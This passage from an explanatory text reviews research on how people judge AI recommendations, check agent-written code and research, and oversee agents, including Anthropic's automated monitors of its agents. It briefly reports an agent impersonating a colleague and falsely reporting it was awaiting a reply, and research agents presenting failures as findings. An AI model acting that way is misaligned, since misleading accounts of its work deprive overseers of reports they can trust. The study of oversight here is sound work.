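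The costs L and c are rarely known either. A missed order from a hotel chain costs far more than a few surplus cushions, and one product may take the planner two minutes while another takes an hour of telephone calls. If a wrong decision costs £50, the program should send her the new products when her time costs less than £10 for each, and decide itself when it costs more. A small error in estimating either cost can therefore change who decides for 400 products at once.

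Even with the right costs, the rule can send the planner more cases than she has time for. Suppose she can decide carefully on 250 new products a week and the program sends her 400. If she rushes through all of them and her accuracy drops to 70 per cent, overall accuracy is 85 per cent. If the program sends her 250 and decides on the other 150 itself, overall accuracy is 86 per cent. The program should therefore rank products by the expected gain from her attention and send her only as many of the top-ranked ones as she has time for, although it will still decide some cases that she would have handled better.

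## Judging a system's recommendation

Under deferral, either the planner or the program decides each case. In many workplaces, a person instead sees both the case and the program's recommendation, then decides. Doctors with diagnostic software work this way, as do judges who see a risk score before ruling on bail. They have already agreed to use the system, so they mainly need to tell its good recommendations from its bad ones.

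Researchers use a standard experiment to study how people judge a system's recommendations. A participant is asked a question to which the researchers know the answer, such as whether a product review is positive or negative. The system recommends an answer, sometimes with an explanation or a statement of its confidence, and the participant decides. Some of the recommendations are wrong. The researchers compare the participant's accuracy with that of people who had no help and, in the better experiments, with that of the system alone.

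### Four outcomes

Each decision in such an experiment has one of four outcomes:

| | Person accepts the recommendation | Person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is correct | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Recommendation is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

The rate at which people agree with a system says little about their judgement, because it adds together the two outcomes in the "accepts" column, one good and one bad. Suppose the program recommends "reorder" or "hold" for 100 products and is right about 80 of them. Three planners could each follow exactly 80 recommendations with very different results (the numbers are invented):

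| | Correct recommendations accepted (of 80) | Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | Agreement with the program | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner A | 80 | 0 | 80% | 100 |
| Planner B | 64 | 16 | 80% | 68 |
| Planner C | 60 | 20 | 80% | 60 |

Planner A catches every mistake. Planner B accepts four-fifths of the recommendations, whether they are right or wrong, and planner C overrules the program only when the program is right. The company would get 80 right decisions if it removed B or C and let the program decide.

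Let q be the share of recommendations that are correct, a the share of correct ones the planner accepts, and b the share of wrong ones she accepts. When there are only two options, she improves on the program if

(1 − q)(1 − b) > q(1 − a)

The left side is the mistakes she catches, and the right side is the correct recommendations she rejects. If the program is right 80 per cent of the time and she catches half its mistakes, she can reject up to one in eight of its correct recommendations before she does worse than the program alone. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, the limit falls to about one in 38. With more than two options her task is harder, because after rejecting a wrong answer she also has to find the right one.

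People can also accept a recommendation that matches what they would have decided anyway. In some experiments, researchers therefore record each participant's answer before showing her the recommendation. If the two match, she has nothing to accept or reject, so only disagreements show how much she relies on the system.

### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the meta-analysis that Afroogh and colleagues used to assign roles to AI. The researchers screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a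 correction for small samples.

Across 370 such effect sizes, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (the 95 per cent confidence interval for this loss is 0.07 to 0.39). A company that had measured how each did alone could therefore have done better by using only the stronger one.

The average loss came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19. That gain came from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides naturally, with a person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the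 whole decision, and the person then chose between their answers. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether this works better.

Combining the two helped when people were better alone and did harm when the AI was. One set of experiments in the meta-analysis shows both patterns with the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

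| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

Results varied widely between experiments, and the average may have changed over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of AI systems, points out that the meta-analysis showed no overall gain or loss when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. That could have meant the loss was disappearing as AI systems and interfaces improved.

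Later evidence does not support this. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the figures. Almost none of the studies were in the earlier set.

| | Experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 | Experiments with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
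| Compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Compared with the better of person or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 (171 effect sizes) |

The loss of 0.35 comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without eight outliers, so it doesn't show that the problem is getting worse. More than 90% of the effect sizes come from experiments that didn't test the AI alone. Those experiments can show that a person works better with AI, but not whether the AI would do as well without the person.

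Agents can also misread papers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves. An auditing agent built on another company's model agreed with 83 per cent of the decisions, made after a full reading, about which papers to include. Vaccaro and colleagues call for larger independent audits. They also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is a correlation across very different experiments.

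### Why explanations often fail to help

An explanation should help people reject bad advice. If the program forecasts 6,000 chairs because it treated a single hotel order as a summer trend, a planner who sees this in the explanation will lower the forecast. Many early experiments seemed to confirm this, since people who saw explanations made more accurate decisions.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the people. In one study of deceptive reviews, people scored 51 per cent, the AI 87 per cent and the two together 75 per cent. Anything that persuades people to accept more of such a system's answers will raise their accuracy, even if they can't tell which answers are wrong.

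The researchers therefore chose cases on which people and AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 in each group passed the screening and finished. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which for reviews highlighted the words or sentences that supported the answer. Participants judging reviews earned an extra bonus only if they scored above 90 per cent. The AI was right 84 per cent of the time, so copying it would not earn them the bonus.

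People working with an AI were more accurate than either alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. On the beer reviews, unaided people scored 82 per cent, those who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89, and those who also saw an explanation scored 88. Explanations written by a person made no significant difference either.

Bansal and colleagues found that the explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy even when the AI was wrong. Most people could see those mistakes for themselves, and the researchers suggest that this taught participants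 to be more sceptical.

### Making it cheaper to check

One reply is that these explanations did not make the AI's answers any easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that whether an explanation helps depends on the cost of checking. On this view, accepting advice unchecked can be a sensible use of time. Let p be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, L the cost of acting on a wrong one, and k the cost of checking. If a check always finds the mistake, it is worthwhile when

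p × L > k

Suppose the program is wrong about 5 per cent of products and a wrong decision costs £50. Checking a recommendation saves at most £2.50 on average. If the planner needs £6 worth of time to work through a product's sales history, she is right to accept the recommendation without checking. An explanation such as "sales rose because of one order on 12 June" might cut the cost of checking to £1, and then she should check. A chart of 40 weighted factors could take longer to check than the sales history, so she would still have no reason to check.

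Some results from Bansal and colleagues fit this argument. When the AI was unsure, one of their designs also highlighted the evidence for the second most likely answer, so a reader could see a complaint at the end of a mostly positive review without searching for it. On the beer reviews, this improved accuracy when the AI was wrong, compared with explaining only the recommended answer. The effect was smaller on the other tasks, and the design did not significantly raise overall accuracy.

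*AutoAnalysis* also found that people gained more from AI when its advice came with an explanation, which the 2024 meta-analysis had not found. But it measured this gain against people working alone, so the explanations could have helped people check the advice, or just persuaded them to accept more of it from an AI that was better at the task than they were. It is plausible that explanations help by making advice easier to check, but evidence for this has to come from cases where the AI is wrong.

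### Deciding before seeing the advice

An easy check doesn't help if people never think to make it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people photographs of meals and asked them to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that had fewer but tasted similar. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, estimating how much each would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar it would taste.

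In a quarter of the cases, the AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and recommended replacing something else. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have noticed that an ingredient such as bread was missing. Yet participants who saw the advice from the start found the right ingredient in only 8 per cent of these cases, compared with 49 per cent for people who had no AI. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people decide whether to follow an AI based on a general impression of its competence, and rarely analyse each explanation.

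The researchers tested three ways to make people think before they accept advice, an approach called cognitive forcing. In one design, participants made their own decision before they saw the AI's and could then change it. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. The results below come from 199 people, each of whom tried two of the experiment's designs:

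| | No AI | Advice and explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's ingredient when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Also chose the best replacement, all cases | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but a lot remained, and people still did much worse on these cases than people without AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is no evidence that deciding first works better than a delay.

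Overall accuracy hardly changed because cognitive forcing also made people reject good advice, a drawback that *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* points out. The averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time if they saw its advice at once, and about 67 per cent with cognitive forcing. If the AI had been wrong in 5 per cent of cases instead of 25, the same rates would mean that cognitive forcing lowered accuracy by almost 4 percentage points. This rough estimate suggests that a company should use such designs only for systems that are often wrong, or for decisions in which accepting a wrong answer is far worse than rejecting a right one.

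Participants also found the cognitive forcing designs more complex. They trusted and liked these designs slightly less, though the differences in trust and liking could be due to chance. Across all the designs that used AI, the people who trusted the system most did worst when it was wrong. A company that chooses an interface by asking planners which one they prefer may therefore choose the one that leads them to accept the most AI mistakes.

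The benefit also depended on how much participants enjoyed mental effort, which Buçinca and colleagues measured. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing helped participants find the right ingredient to replace whether or not they enjoyed mental effort. But only those who enjoyed it got significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the replacement.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) makes the more basic criticism that a system that delays its recommendation still explains only that recommendation. The planner has to consider whether 3,000 chairs would be a better order than 4,000, but the program gives her information only about 4,000.

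### Is overreliance the larger problem?

Cognitive forcing is based on the assumption that people accept too much advice, which *What is Human in Judgment?* seems to contradict. In that experiment, 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under from nine countries who had attended university and had done the same task in 2022.

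In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9 per cent of trials and the general public in 9.0 per cent. The researchers conclude that both groups were more likely to reject correct advice, which happened in about 45 per cent of trials, than to accept wrong advice.

The method of counting probably exaggerates this difference. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. A cadet who correctly said "friendly", received the same answer from the AI and kept her answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The researchers describe keeping only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but the totals suggest that trials with matching advice stayed in. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and about 44 per cent of all those rounds included AI advice. That makes about 519 trials with advice,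 close to the 516 reported in the paper.

For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose the AI was right in half of the 516 trials and the cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as in the practice rounds. The cadets would then have had nothing to change in about 199 of the 258 trials with correct advice. Subtracting these from the 229 rejections the paper reports leaves about 30 real rejections out of 59 opportunities. Cadets accepted wrong advice 20 times, so rejecting correct advice would still be the more common error, but by a much smaller margin. The practice rounds had no time limit, so first answers in the experiment were probably less accurate, and the number of real rejections higher.

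The comparison between cadets and the public is more reliable when the AI's advice was wrong. The researchers estimate that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for practice scores and knowledge of AI. They think military education may explain the gap, but the two surveys took place three years apart and the groups differed in many ways.

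Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the advice's source as extensively tested, while the public hardly reacted. The researchers see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a tested source is sensible outside the laboratory, but it could not improve accuracy in this experiment because advice from a "tested" source was no more likely to be right.

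Overreliance was much higher in the meal experiment, where people who saw the advice immediately picked the AI's wrong ingredient 64 per cent of the time. One likely reason is that everyone in the aircraft experiment had to answer before seeing the advice, and they saw a reminder of that answer when they made their final choice. This resembles cognitive forcing and makes it easy for people to keep their own view. How much people rely on advice therefore depends partly on whether they see it before or after answering, and neither experiment measures a fixed human tendency.

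The system's accuracy also matters. If a program is right 95 per cent of the time, a planner who accepts 100 of its recommendations makes 5 mistakes. A planner who catches all 5 errors but rejects a tenth of the correct recommendations makes 9 or 10. As systems improve, underreliance can become the larger source of error, unless the few remaining mistakes are very serious. For example, an aircraft crew that accepts one wrong "hostile" identification may do more harm than one that questions many correct identifications.

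### Misjudging one's own competence

When a planner and her program disagree, she has to decide which of them is more likely to be right, and that depends partly on how good she thinks she is. Suppose the program is right 80 per cent of the time and she is right 70 per cent of the time, but she believes her own figure is 90. If there are two options and their errors are independent, the chance that she is right when they disagree is

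h(1 − q) / [h(1 − q) + q(1 − h)]

where h is her accuracy and q is the program's. With h at 0.9, she expects to win 69 per cent of their disagreements. With her real accuracy of 0.7, she wins only 37 per cent. She will reject the program's advice when she should accept it, even though she knows exactly how accurate the program is and reasons correctly from her mistaken view of herself.

In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 249 participants answered multiple-choice logic questions with advice from an AI. The study compared how well they thought they had done with how well they had actually done. People who overrated themselves relied on the AI significantly less than others, which made their results worse. Many of them were also among the weakest performers, so the people who most need help may be the least likely to take it. The tendency of people with little skill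 at a task to overestimate how well they do it is known as the Dunning–Kruger effect.

The researchers then tried a tutorial that showed participants the correct answer after they answered a question, and explained why it was right and why their choice was wrong. The tutorial made their estimates of their own ability more accurate. Those who had overrated themselves also relied on the AI more appropriately afterwards, but that improvement was not statistically significant.

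After the tutorial, people who had underrated themselves judged their own ability more accurately, but they relied on the AI less appropriately and answered fewer questions correctly. He and colleagues suggest that learning how good they were made them feel superior to the AI. Underrating themselves may have helped them by accident, because people who do so will defer to a system that really is better. Telling a planner how accurate she is could therefore backfire unless she also learns how accurate the program is on the same products.

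### Setting a limit for each kind of error

A designer can also try to limit both kinds of error without knowing how people judge themselves. In *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) replace the single recommendation with a list. The person names the answers she thinks are plausible, and the AI returns its own list, which may drop some of hers and add others. If H is her list, C is the AI's list and Y is the correct answer, the basic version of the method has two requirements:

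- P(Y not in C, given Y in H) ≤ ε. If she already has the correct answer, the AI should rarely drop it.
- P(Y in C, given Y not in H) ≥ 1 − δ. If she has missed the correct answer, the AI should usually add it.

The designer chooses ε and δ. A hospital might set a very low ε so that the system almost never leads a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis, even if that means longer lists. Noorani and colleagues call the second requirement complementarity, using the word more narrowly than usual.

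Their method extends this to conversations where the person and the AI exchange several lists. Users can decide what counts as already having the correct answer, such as naming it once or insisting on it for two rounds. After each case, the system learns the correct answer and adjusts how readily it drops or adds options. In tests with simulated medical diagnoses and with people solving picture puzzles, the method kept both kinds of error close to the chosen limits. Making the limits stricter or looser also changed people's final accuracy predictably.

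The guarantee covers only the AI's list, so a planner can still pick the wrong figure from a list that contains the right one. The method also needs the correct answer after every case, which is easy to get for puzzles but takes months for a forecast of summer chair sales.

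## Checking work that an AI agent has carried out

A planner who receives a forecast of 4,000 chairs has one number to accept or reject. If she instead asks an AI agent to prepare the summer order, it may extract the sales records, delete duplicates, choose a model, write the code to run it and return an order for 1,000 products with a short summary. In doing so, it would make dozens of choices that she doesn't see.

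Participants in the experiments on advice knew which answer they had to judge, but the planner doesn't know which part of her order to check. The agent may have counted returned chairs as sales, which would make the order wrong for a few products, and she couldn't tell which ones from the order alone. She has to think of a possible mistake, then devise a test that would reveal it.

Reading the agent's log might help, but an error can occur long before its effects appear. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, the median fault occurred 18 per cent of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67 per cent of the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those, no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

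In one example, an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A manager who read only the latest message would have thought that Alex was slow to answer.

### Silent defects in an experiment

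A silent defect is an error in delivered work that the available checks do not reveal. Researchers can study them in software by planting a known error in a program and seeing who finds it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, did this with 36 people who could program in Python.

In initial interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI, some described approving an agent's actions and sending follow-up requests without reading what it had produced. Several did not notice that they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong, such as an AI citing an article that did not exist.

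In the experiment, each participant completed six short tasks with a coding agent that wrote directly into their file. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained a silent defect, and in two it contained an error that made the built-in checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The code had to pass the built-in checks before they handed it over, but they were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

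One task was a billing function that adds up each member's approved charges, subtracts refunds and leaves out cancelled charges. The agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. If A is the approved charges and R the refunds, then:

- correct total = A − R
- delivered total = A

The two totals differ by R, so a test can expose the defect only if it includes a refund (the amounts below are invented):

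| Test | Correct total | Delivered total | Exposes the defect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approved charge of £40 | £40 | £40 | No |
| An approved charge of £40 and a cancelled charge of £15 | £40 | £40 | No |
| An approved charge of £40 and a refund of £40 | £0 | £40 | Yes |

The test with a cancelled charge is sensible, since cancellations are among the requirements, but a hundred tests like it would all pass. A test on input x reveals an error only if the delivered result f(x) differs from the right result g(x) and the tester knows g(x) without relying on the program. If an error affects a share s of all inputs, n tests on randomly chosen inputs will all miss it with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. For an error that affects 2 per cent of inputs, 20 random tests miss it 67 per cent of the time, while someone who suspects that the program mishandles refunds needs to test only one refund.

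### Where the checks broke down

Data were usable for 71 of the tasks with silent defects. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each:

| Stage | Tasks that reached it | What happened in the others |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | – |
| Made some check beyond the built-in ones | 65 | 6 relied on the built-in checks |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 | 23 had only generic checks, and 2 led to a fix by another route |
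| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 5 examined a different risk |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 misread the evidence |
| Fixed it | 26 | 4 did not fix it successfully |

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39 per cent), including the two resolved outside this path, at least one of them by reading and editing the code. For 29 of the 43 defects they missed, nobody tested a specific requirement. Participants reran the supplied example, asked the agent to "check" its code, or did nothing beyond the built-in checks. Simply telling people to check would have changed little, because they already checked in 92 per cent of the tasks.

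Participants did three tasks, saw how their solutions had performed, and then did three more. In the second round they recognised 54 per cent of the defects, up from 31 per cent, and fixed 51 per cent, up from 28 per cent, although they were no more likely to make an extra check. Seeing the results may have taught them to choose better tests. But every participant saw the results, so practice alone could also explain the improvement.

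Participants' confidence did not improve in the same way. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect than when they had missed it (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second). A manager would therefore learn very little about whether the defect had been fixed by asking the person who checked the code how sure they were.

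Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher on average for the one they caught. People also spent longer on tasks in which they resolved the defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), but the 10.8 minutes includes time spent fixing the defect. Measures of gaze and heart rate did not reliably distinguish successful checks from failed ones.

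Programming skill seems to matter more than familiarity with AI. Beginners resolved 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure might make people more careful on the next task. Participants resolved 39 per cent of silent defects that came before a visible failure in the same round and 40 per cent of those that came after one. They resolved 12 of 24 when the defect came immediately after the failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, which suggests that extra care fades quickly once the agent gets something right. But those 11 cases come from only six people. The counts also add up to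 13 resolved defects, while the overall rate of 40 per cent implies 14, and one more in the smaller group would double its rate.

The overall rate of 39 per cent depends heavily on the defects the researchers chose. Participants resolved 75 per cent of the billing defects but only 8 per cent of those in a scheduling task, where the code merged two classes if one began when the other ended. The tasks were short, and one participant said that the work felt too unimportant to justify much effort. No participant worked without the agent, so the experiment cannot show whether people miss more errors in an agent's code than in their own. It does show that people can actively check work and still have little evidence that it is correct.

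### How developers check agents at work

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents in their jobs and found at least four kinds of oversight: configuring the agent before giving it a task, planning the work with it, monitoring it as it runs, and reviewing the result. The first two happen before the agent writes any code, whereas *Looks Fine to Me* mainly tested the final review. Planning may make that review easier, because a developer who has agreed with the agent that, for example, refunds reduce a member's balance already knows one thing to test.

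Because agent-written code was hard to review, some developers also took the shortcut of treating test results as a guarantee that it was correct, even though tests can miss silent defects. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Interviews cannot measure how many errors developers miss as a result. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most had at least seven years' programming experience, so other users may find checking an agent's work harder.

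Tests are a weaker safeguard when the agent writes both the tests and the code. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out that developers rarely write tests before they prompt an AI tool. The tool generates the tests along with the code, and the user has to check whether the tests capture what she wanted. If the agent has misunderstood how refunds work, it may write a test that expects £40 where the right answer is zero, and the faulty code will pass.

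The same paper cites a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which nearly half of developers who used AI tools did not trust the tools' output. Two-thirds said that almost-right solutions left them with more debugging. It also cites a 2026 survey in which less experienced developers reported both the largest productivity gains and the most difficulty reviewing an agent's code.

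Researchers call the effort of checking "verification load". Repeated checking adds to mental load and can contribute to fatigue, according to *When Help Hurts* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), as cited by Dissanayake and colleagues. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2026) studied how increasing automation changes developers' workflows. Dhanorkar and colleagues summarise studies that compare older coding tools with agents, which find that people concentrate more on monitoring and debugging once an agent takes over the execution. Bainbridge described the same change in the operator's job in process plants.

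*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed people who review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague usually examines before they are added. For complicated code, reviewers reported using about as many kinds of checks on an AI's work as on a person's, but with the AI's work they relied less on trust in the author and on the author's explanation. Some split the AI's changes into smaller pieces, and some rejected a change until a person could explain it. These are reviewers' accounts of their own habits and may not be accurate, since the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* also thought they had checked well.

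### When output grows faster than review

Making one part of a job faster helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the overall gain:

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part gets. If writing code takes 60 per cent of a team's time and reviewing it takes 40 per cent (invented figures), an agent that writes ten times faster makes the team only 2.2 times faster. Even instant writing would make the team only 2.5 times faster, unless it also reviews faster or less. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, met this limit as Claude wrote more of the company's code and human review became the constraint.

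*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer each month. The company reached this target in the tenth month, when AI had written about 90 per cent of the pull requests.

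| Measure | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests (start = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of people reviewing (start = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |

Each reviewer therefore handled about twice as many pull requests, and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have read the code carefully before approving it without comment, but the record doesn't show whether they did.

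If the rows of the table cover the same months, people at the company reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before (3.1 × 0.68 / 0.89), even though the share they reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold (3.1 × 0.32 / 0.11).

He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. After an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix within two weeks than to submit a new feature. However, developers reverse or fix a change only after someone notices that it is wrong, so a billing function that ignores refunds could run for months without affecting either measure. The researchers accept that their measures miss such defects and cannot rule out a slower loss of quality. The company was unusually favourable to AI, with no spending limit on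 the tools, so its gain in output is probably near the upper end of what others could expect.

Open-source projects show a smaller change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations, where 17 per cent of pull requests showed traceable use of AI by the end of the period. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests without signs of AI use, the same rate as in early 2024. The rate for those with AI involvement was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so it may come mostly from a few people who submit a lot of AI-written code. Adding AI doesn't always reduce human review, especially when AI writes a modest share of the work.

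### Experts judging an agent's research

Unlike a billing function, a research project may have no written requirements to test it against, so the reviewer has to decide whether the question was worth answering, whether the experiments could answer it, and whether the conclusion follows. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave this job to people who had already spent months on the same questions.

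Kirgis and colleagues took two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One examined the personas that language models adopt. The other looked for a way to detect when a model that works with tables receives data unlike its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing credits, but not the paper itself. Members of the original teams then graded the agent's papers as conference submissions. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

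The reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. Yet the agents had done all of the engineering, except that the researchers fixed one software bug. The agents searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

The agents chose reasonable hypotheses but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets. They also abandoned hypotheses too early and presented the failures as findings. One agent planned to explore different approaches for 36 to 48 hours but stopped after five hours. In the paper on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no signal of this kind would work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

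To see what was wrong, a reader would have had to know which other signals were worth trying. Otherwise, she could easily have been impressed by the number of experiments and by code that reproduced the results. The writing also made the papers harder to check. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, found it so dense and heavily hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done, even though the researchers had already asked for a clearer version.

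The agents also obtained reviews from AI tools, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. In response, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of changing their approach. A correct criticism does little good if the recipient cannot tell that it is more serious than the many minor ones raised with it.

The study's two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But they criticised specific faults, and a repeat of one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went wrong in much the same ways. Newer models may do better. Few companies could routinely check an agent's work this way, because each review took days and required an expert who had already studied the same question.

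### Measuring how much work an AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published its first estimate of how much of its research Claude does. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works without humans. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

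Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

Anthropic based the index on internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate them. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the figures. A model may give too much credit to work by a similar model, or overlook what people contributed in conversations that left no record. The percentage also depends on how the company divides its research into tasks and how it weights them.

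Even an accurate rating would not show how well people check the work, because a supervisor at AL4 can either test every result or approve everything without comment. The index does not measure the quality of the work either. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also did most of a project from a general instruction, but experts rejected the results.

Anthropic's monitoring figures suggest that a person could read very little of what its agents do. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor examined more than a billion of their decisions in August and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Both systems look for dangerous behaviour, so they might not stop an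 agent that ran a badly designed experiment and reported the result honestly.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to employees'. The evaluators could rate a sample of the tasks that the models rated and compare the two sets of ratings. To find out whether supervision works, they would also need to look for errors in finished work that Claude had led and count how many the supervisors had caught.

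## How human feedback changes the system

A planner who finds that an agent has counted returned chairs as sales can correct that week's order. The agent may make the same mistake next week unless her correction also changes how it works. Whether the correction does so depends on what the program shows her, what it lets her say, how it turns her answer into a training signal (the number that a learning algorithm tries to raise or lower), and what she sees afterwards.

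Suppose she thinks a forecast of 4,000 chairs is too high because last year's sales included a single large hotel order. She could express this in several ways:

| Form of feedback | What the planner says | What the program can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "This forecast is wrong" | One case counts as an error |
| Correction | "3,000, not 4,000" | The forecast was 1,000 too high |
| Ranking | "This forecast is better than that one" | The first should score higher than the second |
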